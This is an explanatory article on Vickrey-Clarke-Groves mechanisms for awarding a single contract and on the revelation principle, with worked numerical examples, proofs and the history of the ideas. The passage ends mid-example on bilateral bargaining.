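# Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanisms for awarding a single contract, and the revelation principle

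## What problem does a buyer face when only the suppliers know their costs?

A Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism is a set of rules for making a choice that depends on information held by the people it affects. They report what they know, and the rules set payments so that each does best by reporting truthfully. The economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed the idea in separate papers between 1961 and 1973. One of its simplest uses is awarding a contract when a buyer wants one job done, several firms could do it, and each firm alone knows its own cost. VCG mechanisms belong to mechanism design, the branch of economics that starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules that would produce it. A basic result of that field, the revelation principle, is roughly that if any set of rules can achieve an outcome, then rules that give people reason simply to report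 the truth can achieve it too.

A lot of money is spent through contracts of this kind. Public procurement alone averaged 12.9% of GDP across OECD member countries in 2021, according to OECD figures cited in *At What Cost?* (Palazzotto and Cristi, 2026). Much of it goes through competitive tenders. The most common format is the pay-as-bid tender, in which suppliers submit sealed bids and the lowest bidder wins and is paid what it bid.

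### One buyer, three suppliers

Suppose a buyer values a task at 100. Supplier A could do it at a cost of 60, supplier B at 75 and supplier C at 90. Each knows its own cost, and nobody else does.

If A does the work, the buyer's value exceeds the cost by 40. For B the difference is 25, and for C it is 10. Economists call this difference the surplus, and an outcome is efficient when no other outcome has a larger total surplus, so here the efficient outcome is to hire A. The price does not affect which outcome is efficient, because it only divides the surplus of 40 between the buyer and A. If the buyer pays A 70, the buyer gains 30 and A gains 10; at a price of 65, they gain 35 and 5. If every cost were above 100, the efficient outcome would be to leave the task undone.

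A supplier's type is all its private information relevant to the choice or to anyone's payoff. Here it is a single number, the supplier's cost. Payoffs are quasilinear, which means that a supplier's payoff is the payment it receives minus the cost it incurs. A supplier that does not participate gets a payoff of zero. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, describes money as a yardstick that measures how much someone prefers one outcome to another, and that people can also transfer to each other. Nisan treats the existence of such money as an assumption, though a fairly reasonable one in many circumstances.

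A mechanism is a set of rules that uses the suppliers' messages to choose a supplier and set payments. The definition goes back to Leonid Hurwicz, whose work of 1960 began the field, and it is deliberately broad, covering both sealed tenders and open auctions. Suppliers may send false messages, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) explains that participants will be truthful only if it is in their self-interest. The buyer must usually also respect a participation constraint, which requires that no honest supplier end up worse off than if it had stayed away. A mechanism that made A do the work for 55 would violate this constraint.

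Several assumptions simplify the problem. There is one task, which cannot be split, and all three suppliers would do it equally well. The suppliers are risk-neutral, so they value an even chance of earning 20 the same as a certain 10. They do not collude, and the buyer keeps to the rules it has announced. Costs are also private, meaning that each supplier's cost depends only on its own information. If A learned that B's cost was 75, it would have no reason to revise its own figure of 60. This last assumption is strong. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020) gives the counter-example of companies bidding for an oil lease, where a bidder that saw a rival's geological tests would probably change its own estimate.

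### Asking for costs

The most direct approach is to ask each supplier for its cost and hire the one that reports the lowest. The outcome then depends on how the buyer sets the payment. Nisan discusses the two most natural payment rules for selling an item, and both have a counterpart in procurement.

The buyer might pay a fixed fee of 100 to whichever supplier reports the lowest cost. All three suppliers would profit from the job at that fee, so each tries to win it by reporting the lowest cost the buyer will believe. The buyer then learns nothing from the reports about which supplier is cheapest.

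The buyer might instead pay the winner its reported cost, but this gives suppliers the opposite incentive, to overstate their costs. If A reports its true cost of 60, it wins but makes no profit. If it reports 74 while the others report honestly, it still wins and makes a profit of 14. B and C will overstate too, because an honest report guarantees each of them a profit of zero.

Paying the winner its own report is a pay-as-bid tender, and the reports are better called bids because they may differ from costs. A still faces the hard problem of deciding how far above 60 to bid. It should bid just under 75 if the lowest rival bid will be 75, but just under 90 if that bid will be 90. No single bid is best in both cases, so A has no dominant strategy (a choice at least as good as any other whatever the other suppliers do).

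A can weigh the margin against the risk of losing. Suppose A thinks the lowest rival bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 60 and 100. A bid of *p* in that range then wins with probability (100 − *p*)/40 and earns *p* − 60 if it wins. A's expected profit is largest at *p* = 80, where it has an even chance of earning 20. If A instead thinks the lowest rival bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 70 and 90, its best bid drops to 75, even though its cost is still 60.

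A's rivals are also forming beliefs about A. Economists handle this circularity with the idea of a Bayesian equilibrium. A strategy is a plan for what to bid at each cost the supplier might have. Strategies form a Bayesian equilibrium when each one is best on average, given the supplier's beliefs about the others' costs and the strategies the others use. In a pay-as-bid tender, this means that no supplier, whatever its cost, could raise the product of its margin and its chance of winning by bidding differently. This is a demanding standard, because each supplier must be right about how the others bid as well as what their costs might be.

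### How the wrong firm gets the job

Suppliers can overstate their costs without making the award inefficient. If every supplier added 10 to its cost, A would still bid lowest. In the standard model, the lowest-cost supplier also wins when everyone believes that the suppliers' costs are drawn from the same probability distribution, because the suppliers then follow the same bidding plan and a higher cost leads to a higher bid.

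Suppliers usually differ: one may have a depot next to the site, or a well-known record of cheap work. Kaplan and Zamir (2007), in *Asymmetric First-Price Auctions with Uniform Distributions*, solved the case of a sale with two bidders who differ in this way. Palazzotto and Cristi show that a pay-as-bid tender with a price ceiling is the same game as a sale. If each cost is replaced by the ceiling minus the cost, and each bid by the ceiling minus the bid, the same firm wins with the same profit.

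One of Kaplan and Zamir's examples, reversed in this way, closely fits A and B. The example leaves out C, and the buyer refuses any bid above 100. Everyone believes that A's cost is equally likely to be anything from 40 to 80, and B's anything from 60 to 140. In equilibrium, A bids 60 plus half its cost, and B bids 50 plus half its cost if its cost is below 100. If their actual costs are 60 and 75, A bids 90 and B bids 87.5. B wins, so the work costs 15 more to do than if A had won.

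Each firm's bid is its best response to the other's bidding plan. Given how B bids, a bid of *p* between 80 and 100 wins for A with probability (120 − *p*)/40, so A maximizes (*p* − 60)(120 − *p*) by bidding 90. B wins with probability (100 − *p*)/20, so it maximizes (*p* − 75)(100 − *p*) by bidding 87.5. A can hold out for a margin of 30 because half the time B's cost is above 100 and B cannot compete at all. B settles for a margin of 12.5 because it knows its rival's cost is probably low. Under these two plans, B wins the job from a cheaper A whenever B's cost is higher by less than 20, which happens in 3 tenders out of 16.

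Palazzotto and Cristi look for the worst equilibrium over all possible beliefs about costs. If costs and bids must both lie between a floor and a ceiling, the winner's expected cost is at most 1 + (*R* − 1)/*e*² times the expected lowest cost, where *R* is the ceiling divided by the floor and 1/*e*² is about 0.135. With a floor of 50 and a ceiling of 100, the winner's expected cost is at most 13.5% above the expected lowest cost.

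Without a ceiling on bids, the guarantee fails. Palazzotto and Cristi construct equilibria in which every supplier picks its bid at random from some very high level upwards, with probabilities that leave its rivals indifferent among bids in that range. When bids run into the thousands, a cost difference of 15 or 30 hardly matters, so each supplier wins about equally often. For A, B and C, the expected cost of the work would then be close to 75, the average of their three costs, even if all three firms knew each other's costs exactly. Adding more low-cost suppliers does not rule out such equilibria. They do require a buyer who will pay any price, so they do not apply to a buyer who values the work at 100. Real agencies can also limit what they pay. European rules let a contracting authority reject a tender above its budget, and the Japanese government sets a secret maximum price for construction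 work. The smaller waste in the Kaplan and Zamir example arises even with a ceiling, so it is a better guide to the problem a careful buyer faces.

### Vickrey's route to the question

The economist A. P. Lerner had suggested that a state agency could use "counterspeculation" to keep trade efficient in markets with few traders, but he had not made clear how the agency should do this. William Vickrey started from this idea, rather than from contracts, and explored what it might involve in his 1961 paper *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*.

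An agency that knew the right price could simply post it. In the example, any price between 60 and 75 would work, because only A would accept. But the agency would have to work out the price from what the traders said and did, and they would gain by misleading it. Vickrey argued that the agency needed unbiased cost reports from the sellers, and therefore had to act in a way that gave them a motive to provide those reports. He found a way to do this for goods that come in many small units. For each unit, the agency pays the seller the price that would have ruled if the seller had stopped at that unit, so no seller gains directly by misreporting. The scheme was expensive, because the agency would pay out more than it took in. It would also give firms a reason to merge, and Vickrey thought it highly doubtful that anyone could fully justify it.

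The prospects were better for a single indivisible item, for which Vickrey compared two kinds of open auction. In the ordinary kind, restated for a buyer, suppliers publicly undercut one another until one is left. B drops out at 75, and A gets the job at about that price. A only has to check whether the current price is still above its cost of 60. In a Dutch auction, which Dutch markets use to sell flowers, the price falls from a high level until someone accepts it. A buyer's version would start low and rise. A must then decide how long to hold out, knowing only that no rival has accepted yet.

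Vickrey attached much more importance to sealed tenders than to auctions as such, and gave a construction contract as the first example. He pointed out that the usual pay-as-bid tender is logically the same as the Dutch auction, because choosing a sealed bid is the same decision as choosing the price at which to stop the clock. The sealed procedure that matches the ordinary auction is the second-price tender, in which the lowest bidder wins and is paid the second-lowest bid. Bidding true cost is a dominant strategy in this tender, so A can bid its true cost of 60 and be paid 75.

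The second-price rule has a clearer advantage on efficiency than on price. When the bidders look alike beforehand, Vickrey found that first-price and second-price sealed bidding give the same price on average, although the price varies more under the second-price rule. When the bidders do not look alike, the second-price rule still picks the right firm, but whoever runs the sale or tender may get a better or worse price than under the first-price rule. Vickrey could solve only a simplified version of that case, in which everybody knows one bidder's value, and he found that either rule could give the better price, depending on the numbers.

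Vickrey also saw that the second-price rule would save bidders effort, regardless of who wins. In a pay-as-bid tender, a firm must estimate what the job would cost its rivals, how they are likely to bid and how much they want the work. The second-price rule makes all of this "entirely superfluous", because A needs to know only its own cost. Easier bidding might in turn attract more bidders, perhaps including a better one. Vickrey expected the saving to be small where assessing rivals' positions takes much the same work as assessing one's own, as with wholesalers who bid on a lot to resell in a shared market, and larger where bidders' circumstances differ.

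## How does the VCG mechanism choose a supplier and set the payment?

For A, B and C, the VCG mechanism leads to the same result as a second-price tender, but from a more general starting point. It also covers cases that the second-price rule does not settle, such as a tender with only one bidder. The buyer takes three steps:

1. It asks every supplier for a sealed report of its cost.
2. It works out the reported surplus of each possible outcome and chooses the outcome where this is largest. For hiring a supplier, the reported surplus is the buyer's value minus that supplier's reported cost. For buying nothing, it is zero.
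3. It works out a payment for every supplier, including the losers, from the same reports.

If the buyer values the job at 100 and the suppliers honestly report costs of 60, 75 and 90, hiring A, who reported 60, gives the largest surplus, so A gets the job. Because all three would do the job equally well, the lowest report always gives the largest surplus, but it may not when offers differ in quality.

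### The payment formula

The payment to a supplier starts from the welfare of everyone else, which for A means B, C and the buyer. This welfare includes the buyer's value, even though the buyer makes no report. Nisan similarly treats a government deciding whether to build a bridge as an extra player whose preferences everybody knows. Welfare excludes payments, just as the surplus excluded the price.

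Write *x* for an outcome, *x*\* for the outcome that the buyer chooses, and *W*₋ᵢ(*x*) for the reported welfare of everyone except supplier *i* at outcome *x*. The payment is then

payment to *i* = *W*₋ᵢ(*x*\*) − *h*ᵢ

The term *h*ᵢ can depend on the buyer's value and on the other suppliers' reports, but not on *i*'s own report. Economists call this a Groves payment because *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) introduced payments of this form. The welfare figures in the running example are as follows.

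| Outcome | Total surplus | Everyone except A | Everyone except B | Everyone except C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire A | 40 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Hire B | 25 | 25 | 100 | 25 |
| Hire C | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Buy nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When A does the work, the total welfare of everyone except A is 100, because the buyer gets its full value and neither B nor C bears any cost. When B does the work, that total is 25, which is the buyer's 100 minus B's cost of 75.

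The simplest choice would be to set every *h* to zero. The buyer would then pay A 100 and pay B and C 40 each, a total of 180 for a job worth 100. The suppliers would have good reason to be honest, but the buyer would lose 80 by going ahead with the project and would do better to abandon it.

The usual choice of *h*ᵢ, from Clarke's *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods* (1971), is the highest welfare that everyone else could have reached without supplier *i*. Without A, the buyer would hire B, for a surplus of 25. The buyer therefore pays A 100 − 25 = 75, and A earns 15. Without B, the buyer would still hire A, for a surplus of 40, so B's payment is 40 − 40 = 0. By the same calculation, C's payment is also 0.

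"Without supplier *i*" means, as in Nisan, that the buyer counts only the outcomes that would be possible if supplier *i* did not take part, so the "Hire A" row drops out when the buyer calculates A's *h*. Nisan first states Clarke's rule for settings in which no outcome costs anyone anything, and there *h*ᵢ is the most that the others could get from any outcome. If the buyer applied that version to a tender, the best outcome for the others would be that A does the work and bears the cost, which is worth 100 to them. A would then receive 100 − 100 = 0 and lose 60.

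The formula is much simpler for a single contract. The buyer would have made the same choice without a losing supplier, so the two terms of the loser's payment cancel and it receives zero. For the winner, the first term is the buyer's value, *V*. The second is *V* minus the lowest of the other reports, or zero if that report is above *V* or there are no other reports. Subtracting the second term from the first gives the winner's payment, which is the second-lowest report or *V*, whichever is smaller.

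The buyer's value affects the payment when competition is weak. Suppose the buyer values the task at 70. A is still worth hiring but B is not, so without A the buyer would buy nothing. A's *h* is therefore zero, and A receives 70 and earns 10. In a plain second-price tender, the buyer would have paid 75 for a task it values at 70. If the buyer values the task at 100 but A is the only bidder, the buyer pays A the full 100 and A earns 40.

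In both cases the buyer gains nothing. More generally, the buyer's gain equals the surplus it could have had without the winner, which is 25 in the original example. A buyer that cared more about its spending than about efficiency might try to do better by understating its value, but it would risk turning away a supplier worth hiring.

### Why no supplier gains by misreporting

Each supplier has a critical payment, which is the highest cost it could have reported and still won. The buyer's value and the other suppliers' reports determine this payment, which is 75 for A and 60 for B in the original example. A winner receives its critical payment, so its own report affects whether it gets the job but not the price.

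A supplier whose true cost is below its critical payment, like A, wins the job at a profit by reporting honestly. Overstating its cost makes no difference as long as the report stays below the critical payment, so A would still be paid 75 if it reported 74. If A reported 80, B would get the job and A would lose a profit of 15. Understating doesn't help either, since A would have won anyway at the same price.

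If a supplier's true cost is above its critical payment, as B's is, it loses the contract and earns zero whether it reports honestly or overstates its cost. Understating changes the outcome only if B reports less than 60, in which case B wins and receives 60 for a job that costs it 75. A supplier whose cost exactly equals its critical payment earns zero whether it wins or loses.

Whether A's critical payment comes from B's true cost or from a bluff, A can do no better than report its true cost of 60, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

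Other reports often work as well as A's true cost of 60. Against rival reports of 75 and 90, A would have done just as well by reporting 10. But A reports before it knows its rivals' reports, and every false report does worse than the truth against some possible rival reports. If A reports 65 and B reports 62, A misses a job on which it would have made 2. If A reports 55 and B reports 57, A wins the job and loses 3.

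Vickrey gave essentially this argument for sales, then asked whether a third-price rule, which in a tender would pay the winner the third-lowest bid, might be better still. If everyone bid honestly, A would receive 90. But B could bid 55, win the job and receive the same 90. B would make a profit of 15, and the work would cost 15 more than if A had done it. Suppliers would therefore want to bid below cost, by an amount that depended on what they expected their rivals to do. Vickrey concluded that the third-price rule would bring back the guesswork and the risk of choosing the wrong firm.

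A second proof of truthfulness works directly from the Groves formula, which gives:

A's payoff = *W*₋A(*x*\*) − *h*A − A's true cost at *x*\*

The first and last terms add up to the total surplus at the chosen outcome, calculated from A's true cost and the other suppliers' reported costs. A cannot influence *h*A, so it wants the buyer to choose the outcome that maximizes this surplus.

Brown University's *The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism* (2025), a set of lecture notes, completes the proof by imagining that the participant could choose the outcome. A would choose the outcome with the largest total surplus given its true cost, while the buyer chooses the one with the largest total surplus given A's reported cost. If A reports honestly, the buyer therefore makes the choice that A would have made. A false report cannot lead to a better outcome for A and may lead to a worse one. When A reports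 80, for example, the total surplus falls from 40 to 25, and A's payoff falls by the same 15.

This proof is more useful than the proof by cases because it does not depend on there being one job and one winner. Narahari (2012), in *The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms*, gives the example of a buyer that needs a two-stage supply chain and must hire one of two pairs of firms. The firms in the first pair have costs of 10 each, and those in the second have costs of 5 and 20. The buyer hires the first pair, for a total cost of 20. Without either member of that pair, the work would cost 25, so each member receives 25 minus its partner's cost of 10, which is 15. The two payments total 30, which is more than the second pair's total cost. The second-price rule could not set these payments, because no firm bids for the whole job.

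The buyer can also restrict the outcomes it will consider. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, mention a buyer that wants to limit its purchases from first-time bidders. Such a buyer rules out some outcomes and applies the same formula to the rest, and the same proof still holds. The buyer has less freedom in setting payments. Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, proved that, under fairly weak conditions, only Groves payments make honesty a dominant strategy when the choice is always efficient.

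### Ties and participation

Suppose B's cost is also 60. Hiring either firm then gives the same surplus of 40, so the buyer needs a way to break the tie. Vickrey assumed a random draw when he analyzed tied bids. The winner receives the other firm's report of 60, which just covers its cost, so each firm earns zero whether it wins or loses. A could make sure of winning by reporting 59, but it would still receive 60 and earn nothing.

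The general proof covers all ties, because when two outcomes have the same total surplus, each supplier's payoff is the same under both. Any tie-breaking rule therefore preserves truthfulness. For example, the buyer could announce that a local firm will always win ties. The same holds for a tie between hiring a supplier and buying nothing. If the lowest report equals the buyer's value, the supplier who made it would earn zero from the job if the report is honest.

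Ties are also the buyer's best case. It pays 60 for the work and keeps the entire surplus of 40.

VCG must also satisfy the participation constraint, which means that an honest supplier never loses by taking part. Under Clarke's rule, an honest supplier's payoff is the largest total surplus with that supplier present minus the largest total surplus without it. For A this is 40 − 25 = 15, and for B and C it is 40 − 40 = 0. The difference cannot be negative, because adding a supplier gives the buyer a new option without removing any existing ones.

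This reasoning relies on two conditions that Narahari states. Adding a participant must not remove any possible outcome, and a participant must not suffer from the outcome the others would have chosen without it. Both hold in a simple tender, where a losing supplier bears no cost. The guarantee also holds when rivals lie, because an honest supplier either loses and gets zero, or wins and is paid at least its cost.

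Truthfulness alone would not protect suppliers in this way. Suppose the buyer raised every supplier's *h* by 20, in effect an entry fee. A would receive 55 for work that costs it 60, while B and C would each pay 20 without winning the contract. If all three took part, they would still do best to report honestly, because none of them could change the fee. But if they could foresee this result, they would all stay away. Brown University's proof of truthfulness covers Groves payments in general, but its proof that participants do not lose by joining relies on Clarke's rule.

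### What Clarke and Groves added

According to Ausubel and Milgrom, economists largely ignored Vickrey's single-contract rule for a decade. Clarke and Groves came to the same idea while working on other problems, and Groves cited neither Vickrey nor Clarke.

Clarke was interested in public goods, such as street lighting, which many people share. If a town charges residents according to how much they say they value the lamps, each gains by understating that value and leaving the others to pay. Clarke proposed that society, perhaps through a court, first assign everyone a share of the cost. Residents would then report how much they valued each additional unit, and their reports would determine how many units to provide.

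Suppose each lamp costs 30 and the court assigns 15 of this to each of two residents, Ann and Ben. Ann values the first lamp at 25, the second at 20 and the third at 12. Ben values them at 20, 14 and 8. Together they value the first two lamps at 45 and 34, but the third at only 20, so the town should install two.

Clarke's method calculates Ann's charge by first finding what the town would have done if she had reported nothing. It would have used her assigned share of 15 in place of her values. Added to Ben's values, this gives 35 for the first lamp and 29 for the second, so the town would have installed only one. Ann pays her 15 for that lamp. The town installs the second lamp because of her report, so she pays the part of its cost that Ben's value does not cover, 30 − 14 = 16. The second lamp is worth 20 to her, so she gains 4 from it. If she had claimed that it was worth only 10, the town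 would have installed only one lamp, and she would have missed out on that gain.

Ben's report does not change the number of lamps, so he pays 15 for each of the two lamps. The town collects 61 for lamps that cost 60. Clarke showed that the charges always cover the cost and usually exceed it, but expected the excess to be tiny in large groups. In one calculation with more than ten participants, the excess was at most 0.05% of the cost.

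Clarke's main contribution to the tender is the comparison with what would have happened if a participant had stayed silent. Ann has a default share of the cost, so the town can still provide lamps for her if she says nothing. A buyer cannot hire a supplier that has not made an offer, so in a tender the comparison is with the best outcome that excludes that supplier.

Groves studied a large organization in which a head office coordinates several units. In the main example, the head divides a scarce resource among enterprises. Each manager knows how productive the resource would be in their own enterprise and keeps its profit, so a manager may gain by sending the head false information. Under Groves's scheme, the head also pays each manager the profit it expects all the other units to make, minus a fixed charge. Each manager then has a stake in the expected profit of the whole organization,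 because this payment is added to the profit from their own enterprise. The fixed charge corresponds to *h*.

Groves's original theorem was weaker than the result for tenders, because it showed only that honest reporting and good decisions are best for each manager when the others also report honestly and decide well. It also assumed that one unit's circumstances reveal nothing about another's. Holmström credits a 1975 paper by Groves and Loeb with proving that the same scheme makes honesty a dominant strategy when participants can communicate their preferences in full. Clarke had already proved this for preferences that differ in only one dimension, which is enough for a tender where only the suppliers' costs are unknown.

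Groves emphasized how little the head needs to know, and compared the scheme with two familiar ways of paying managers. The head could pay a wage to managers who make the right decision and nothing to those who do not. This gives managers the right incentive, but the head would have to know the right decision, which depends on information the managers hold. The head could instead give each manager a share of the organization's total profit. This requires much less knowledge, but the head must observe the total, and one manager's bad decision reduces everybody's pay.

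In a tender, the buyer using the wage scheme would have to reward suppliers for honest reports, which it could do only if it already knew their costs. With profit-sharing, it would have to audit the winner's accounts to find out what the job actually cost.

Under Groves's scheme, the head calculates the payments from the same messages it uses to make its decision, and it does not have to check whether they are accurate. Likewise, the buyer in the running example uses its own value of 100 and the three reports both to choose A and to set A's payment at 75. It does not need to form beliefs about the suppliers' costs, as the bidders in a pay-as-bid tender must, or find out whether A's cost was really 60. If the true figure were 50 or 70, A would still be the right choice and 75 would still be the right payment.

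## Why can a designer consider only mechanisms that ask for the truth?

In the running example, VCG pays A 75 for work that costs 60. A buyer who finds this expensive might hope to do better with several rounds of bidding, a secret maximum price, or private talks with the last two firms. The economist Roger Myerson noted in *Optimal Auction Design* (1981) that the search for the best procedure might seem unmanageable, because there is no limit to how complicated participants' strategies can be. The revelation principle makes the search manageable by letting the designer consider only mechanisms that give suppliers reason to report their types honestly.

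### Two versions and one proof

In a direct mechanism, participants only report their types. The mechanism is truthful if honest reporting is an equilibrium. The revelation principle has a version for each kind of equilibrium.

In the dominant-strategy version of the revelation principle, if a mechanism gives every supplier a dominant strategy, whatever its type, then there is a direct mechanism in which honesty is a dominant strategy. For every combination of types, the direct mechanism chooses the same supplier and sets the same payments as the original. The Bayesian version replaces dominant strategies with Bayesian equilibrium, given the suppliers' beliefs about one another. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979) proved both versions in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*.

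The proof shows how to build the direct mechanism. Take any procedure and one of its equilibria, in which each supplier's message depends on its type. The message could be a single bid or a complete plan for a month of negotiations. The buyer now replaces the old procedure with a new one:

1. Each supplier reports its type to the buyer in confidence.
2. The buyer works out the message that each supplier would have sent in the old equilibrium if its type were the one it reported.
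3. The buyer applies the old rules to those messages and carries out the result.

If everyone is honest, the buyer uses the same messages as before, so the result is the same. Honesty is also an equilibrium. Suppose A, whose cost is 60, considers reporting 70. The buyer would then use the message that A would have sent if its cost were 70. But A could have sent that message under the old rules and had no reason to, because its equilibrium message was at least as good. As Myerson put it, a bidder who could gain by lying in the new mechanism could have gained by "lying to himself" in the old one.

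The two versions of the revelation principle differ in what A must assume about its rivals. If A's old strategy was dominant, it was best against any messages the others might send, including those the buyer now works out for them. A therefore does best to be honest even if the others lie about their types. If the old strategies formed only a Bayesian equilibrium, A's message was best on average against rivals who followed their own equilibrium strategies. When the rivals are honest, the buyer works out the messages they would have sent under those strategies, so A does best to be honest if it expects the others to be.

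Brown University's lecture notes *Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle* (2025) illustrate the dominant-strategy version of the principle with an altered second-price auction. In the equivalent tender, the lowest bidder wins and receives half of the second-lowest bid. Each supplier's dominant strategy is to bid twice its cost, so A, B and C, whose costs are 60, 75 and 90, bid 120, 150 and 180, and A receives 75. To convert this into a tender that asks for the truth, the buyer asks for costs, doubles them, and pays the winner half of the second-lowest doubled cost. The winner therefore receives the second-lowest reported cost, as in an ordinary second-price tender.

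### Converting a pay-as-bid tender

The pay-as-bid tender is a harder case, because its suppliers have no dominant strategy. Suppose only A and B compete, and the buyer refuses any bid above 100. Everyone believes that each firm's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, independently of the other's.

To find an equilibrium, suppose A expects B's bid to be equally likely to fall anywhere between some lowest bid *L* and 100. If A has cost *c* and bids *p* in that range, it wins with probability (100 − *p*)/(100 − *L*). Its expected profit is therefore

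(*p* − *c*)(100 − *p*)/(100 − *L*)

This is largest when *p* is halfway between *c* and 100, at (100 + *c*)/2. The value of *L* does not matter, as long as this bid is not below *L*. If both firms bid this way, their bids are spread evenly between 50 and 100, so A's expectation is correct with *L* = 50. The same reasoning applies to B, so the two strategies form a Bayesian equilibrium. With a cost of 60, A bids 80.

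In the direct version, the buyer asks for costs, hires the firm with the lower report and pays it (100 + report)/2. Suppose A's cost is *c*, it reports *r*, and B is honest. A wins if B's cost is above *r*, which has probability (100 − *r*)/100, so its expected profit is

[(100 + *r*)/2 − *c*] × (100 − *r*)/100

The derivative of A's expected profit with respect to *r* simplifies to (*c* − *r*)/100. It is positive when *r* is below *c* and negative when *r* is above *c*, so A's expected profit is largest when it reports its true cost. If A's cost is 60, reporting 60 gives it a 40% chance of earning 20, for an expected profit of 8. Reporting 50 or 70 would give an expected profit of 7.5.

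Honesty is a Bayesian equilibrium here but not a dominant strategy. The table compares A's profit when its cost is 60 under this mechanism and in a second-price tender.

| B's report | Converted tender, A reports 60 | Converted tender, A reports 74 | Second-price tender, A reports 60 | Second-price tender, A reports 74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 65 | 20 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 75 | 20 | 27 | 15 | 15 |
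| 90 | 20 | 27 | 30 | 30 |

In the second-price tender, reporting 74 never earns A more than reporting the truth, but in the converted tender it does whenever B reports above 74. A reports truthfully there only because B might report between 60 and 74, in which case A would lose the contract by reporting 74.

If both firms are honest, the two mechanisms choose the same firm and, as Vickrey found, cost the buyer the same on average. If A's cost is 60 and it wins, it receives 80 on average under either mechanism.

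They differ in what the buyer must know. The converted tender's payment formula comes from the equilibrium bids, which depend on what the firms believe about each other. If A were certain that B's cost was 75, it would report 74. Dasgupta and colleagues proved more generally that, for any rule that assigns an outcome to each combination of types, honesty is a Bayesian equilibrium under every possible set of beliefs only if it is also a dominant strategy. If a lie is more profitable than the truth against even one combination of rivals' types, it is also more profitable for a supplier who is certain of facing that combination. For the Bayesian version, Dasgupta and colleagues therefore assume that everyone, including the planner, knows everyone's beliefs. They suggest that this might happen if the planner published figures on how often each type had occurred in the past.

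### From voting to hidden actions

The revelation principle began in voting theory. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, confirmed a conjecture that every significant voting system that does not rely on chance sometimes rewards voters for misrepresenting their preferences. The proof used a more general theorem that only a trivial game form can guarantee every player a dominant strategy whatever the players want. A game form is a set of rules that turns strategies into outcomes without specifying how much the players value those outcomes. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits Gibbard's paper with the first version of the revelation principle.

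Gibbard's theorem does not rule out VCG, because VCG only has to work when payoffs are quasilinear. Dasgupta and colleagues observed that every earlier paper to find a mechanism with honesty as a dominant strategy had dealt with a special setting. Some limited the participants' preferences, as Clarke did, and others studied economies so large that no single lie could make much difference.

The Bayesian version of the revelation principle needed a theory of games between players with different information, which John Harsanyi supplied in 1967. Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), lists five sets of researchers who then found the principle independently: Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin; Harris and Townsend; Holmström; Rosenthal; and Myerson. Myerson's version circulated as a working paper, *Incentive Compatability and the Bargaining Problem* (1977),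 two years before it appeared in a journal.

In 1982 Myerson extended the principle to people who can also take hidden actions. For example, a builder that wins a contract might use cheaper materials than the contract specifies. In the general version, everyone reports to a trustworthy mediator, who then privately recommends an action to each person. The Nobel lecture explains how the mediator chooses these recommendations. The mediator works out what people would have reported under the old rules, truthfully or not, and what instructions they would then have received. The mediator then recommends whatever each person would have done on receiving those instructions. If the builder would have ignored the specification and used cheap materials, the mediator recommends cheap materials. Obedience is then an equilibrium for the same reason as honesty, but the building is no better than it would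 have been under the old rules.

This version also includes correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, as a special case. If nobody has private information, the mediator only has to recommend actions that nobody wants to depart from. Myerson points out in *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility* that this is the definition of a correlated equilibrium.

### A search becomes a list of inequalities

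With the revelation principle, a designer can describe everything that any procedure could achieve. Suppose a supplier reports a cost of *r* while its rivals report honestly. As in Ozdaglar and Rahul (2005), in *Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle*, write *q*(*r*) for its chance of winning and *m*(*r*) for its expected payment. If its true cost is *c*, its expected profit is *m*(*r*) − *c* × *q*(*r*). Myerson's 1981 paper imposes three kinds of constraint, which take this form in a tender:

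- For any set of reports, the suppliers' chances of winning cannot be negative or add up to more than 1, because there is only one job.
- An honest supplier must expect at least zero profit, so *m*(*c*) − *c* × *q*(*c*) ≥ 0 for every cost *c*.
- Lying must not pay, so *m*(*c*) − *c* × *q*(*c*) ≥ *m*(*r*) − *c* × *q*(*r*) for every true cost *c* and every report *r*.

Any direct mechanism that satisfies these constraints is feasible, and by the revelation principle, no other procedure can achieve a result in Bayesian equilibrium that these mechanisms can't. The buyer can therefore choose a goal, such as paying as little as possible, and look for the direct mechanism that best meets it within the constraints. Myerson used this method to find the best auction for a seller.

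The constraints also show what no procedure can do. Suppose a government wants to support struggling firms by giving a firm a better chance of winning when its cost is 80 than when it is 60. The firm must not gain by reporting 80 when its cost is 60, or by reporting 60 when its cost is 80:

*m*(60) − 60 × *q*(60) ≥ *m*(80) − 60 × *q*(80)

*m*(80) − 80 × *q*(80) ≥ *m*(60) − 80 × *q*(60)

Adding the two inequalities cancels the payments and leaves 20 × *q*(60) ≥ 20 × *q*(80), so the firm's chance of winning cannot be higher at a cost of 80 than at 60. The government could give the firm the same chance at both costs, but it could give a better chance at the higher cost only if it had a way to check costs. This argument assumes that the firm has the same beliefs about its rivals at either cost.

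The Nobel lecture uses the same method to show that two parties cannot always reach a worthwhile deal. Restated for a contract, the example has one supplier, whose cost is 0 or 80, and one buyer, whose value is 100 or 20. Each party knows only its own figure. The two possible costs are equally likely, as are the two possible values, and cost and value are independent. The work is worth doing unless the cost is 80 and the value is 20.

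A mediator might ask the buyer for its value and the supplier for its cost, approve the work whenever the reported value exceeds the reported cost, and set the price halfway between them. If the supplier's cost is 0 and it says so, it receives 10 or 50 with equal chances, for an average of 30. If it claims a cost of 80 instead, it gets the job only half the time but receives 90 when it does, for an average of 45, so it would lie.

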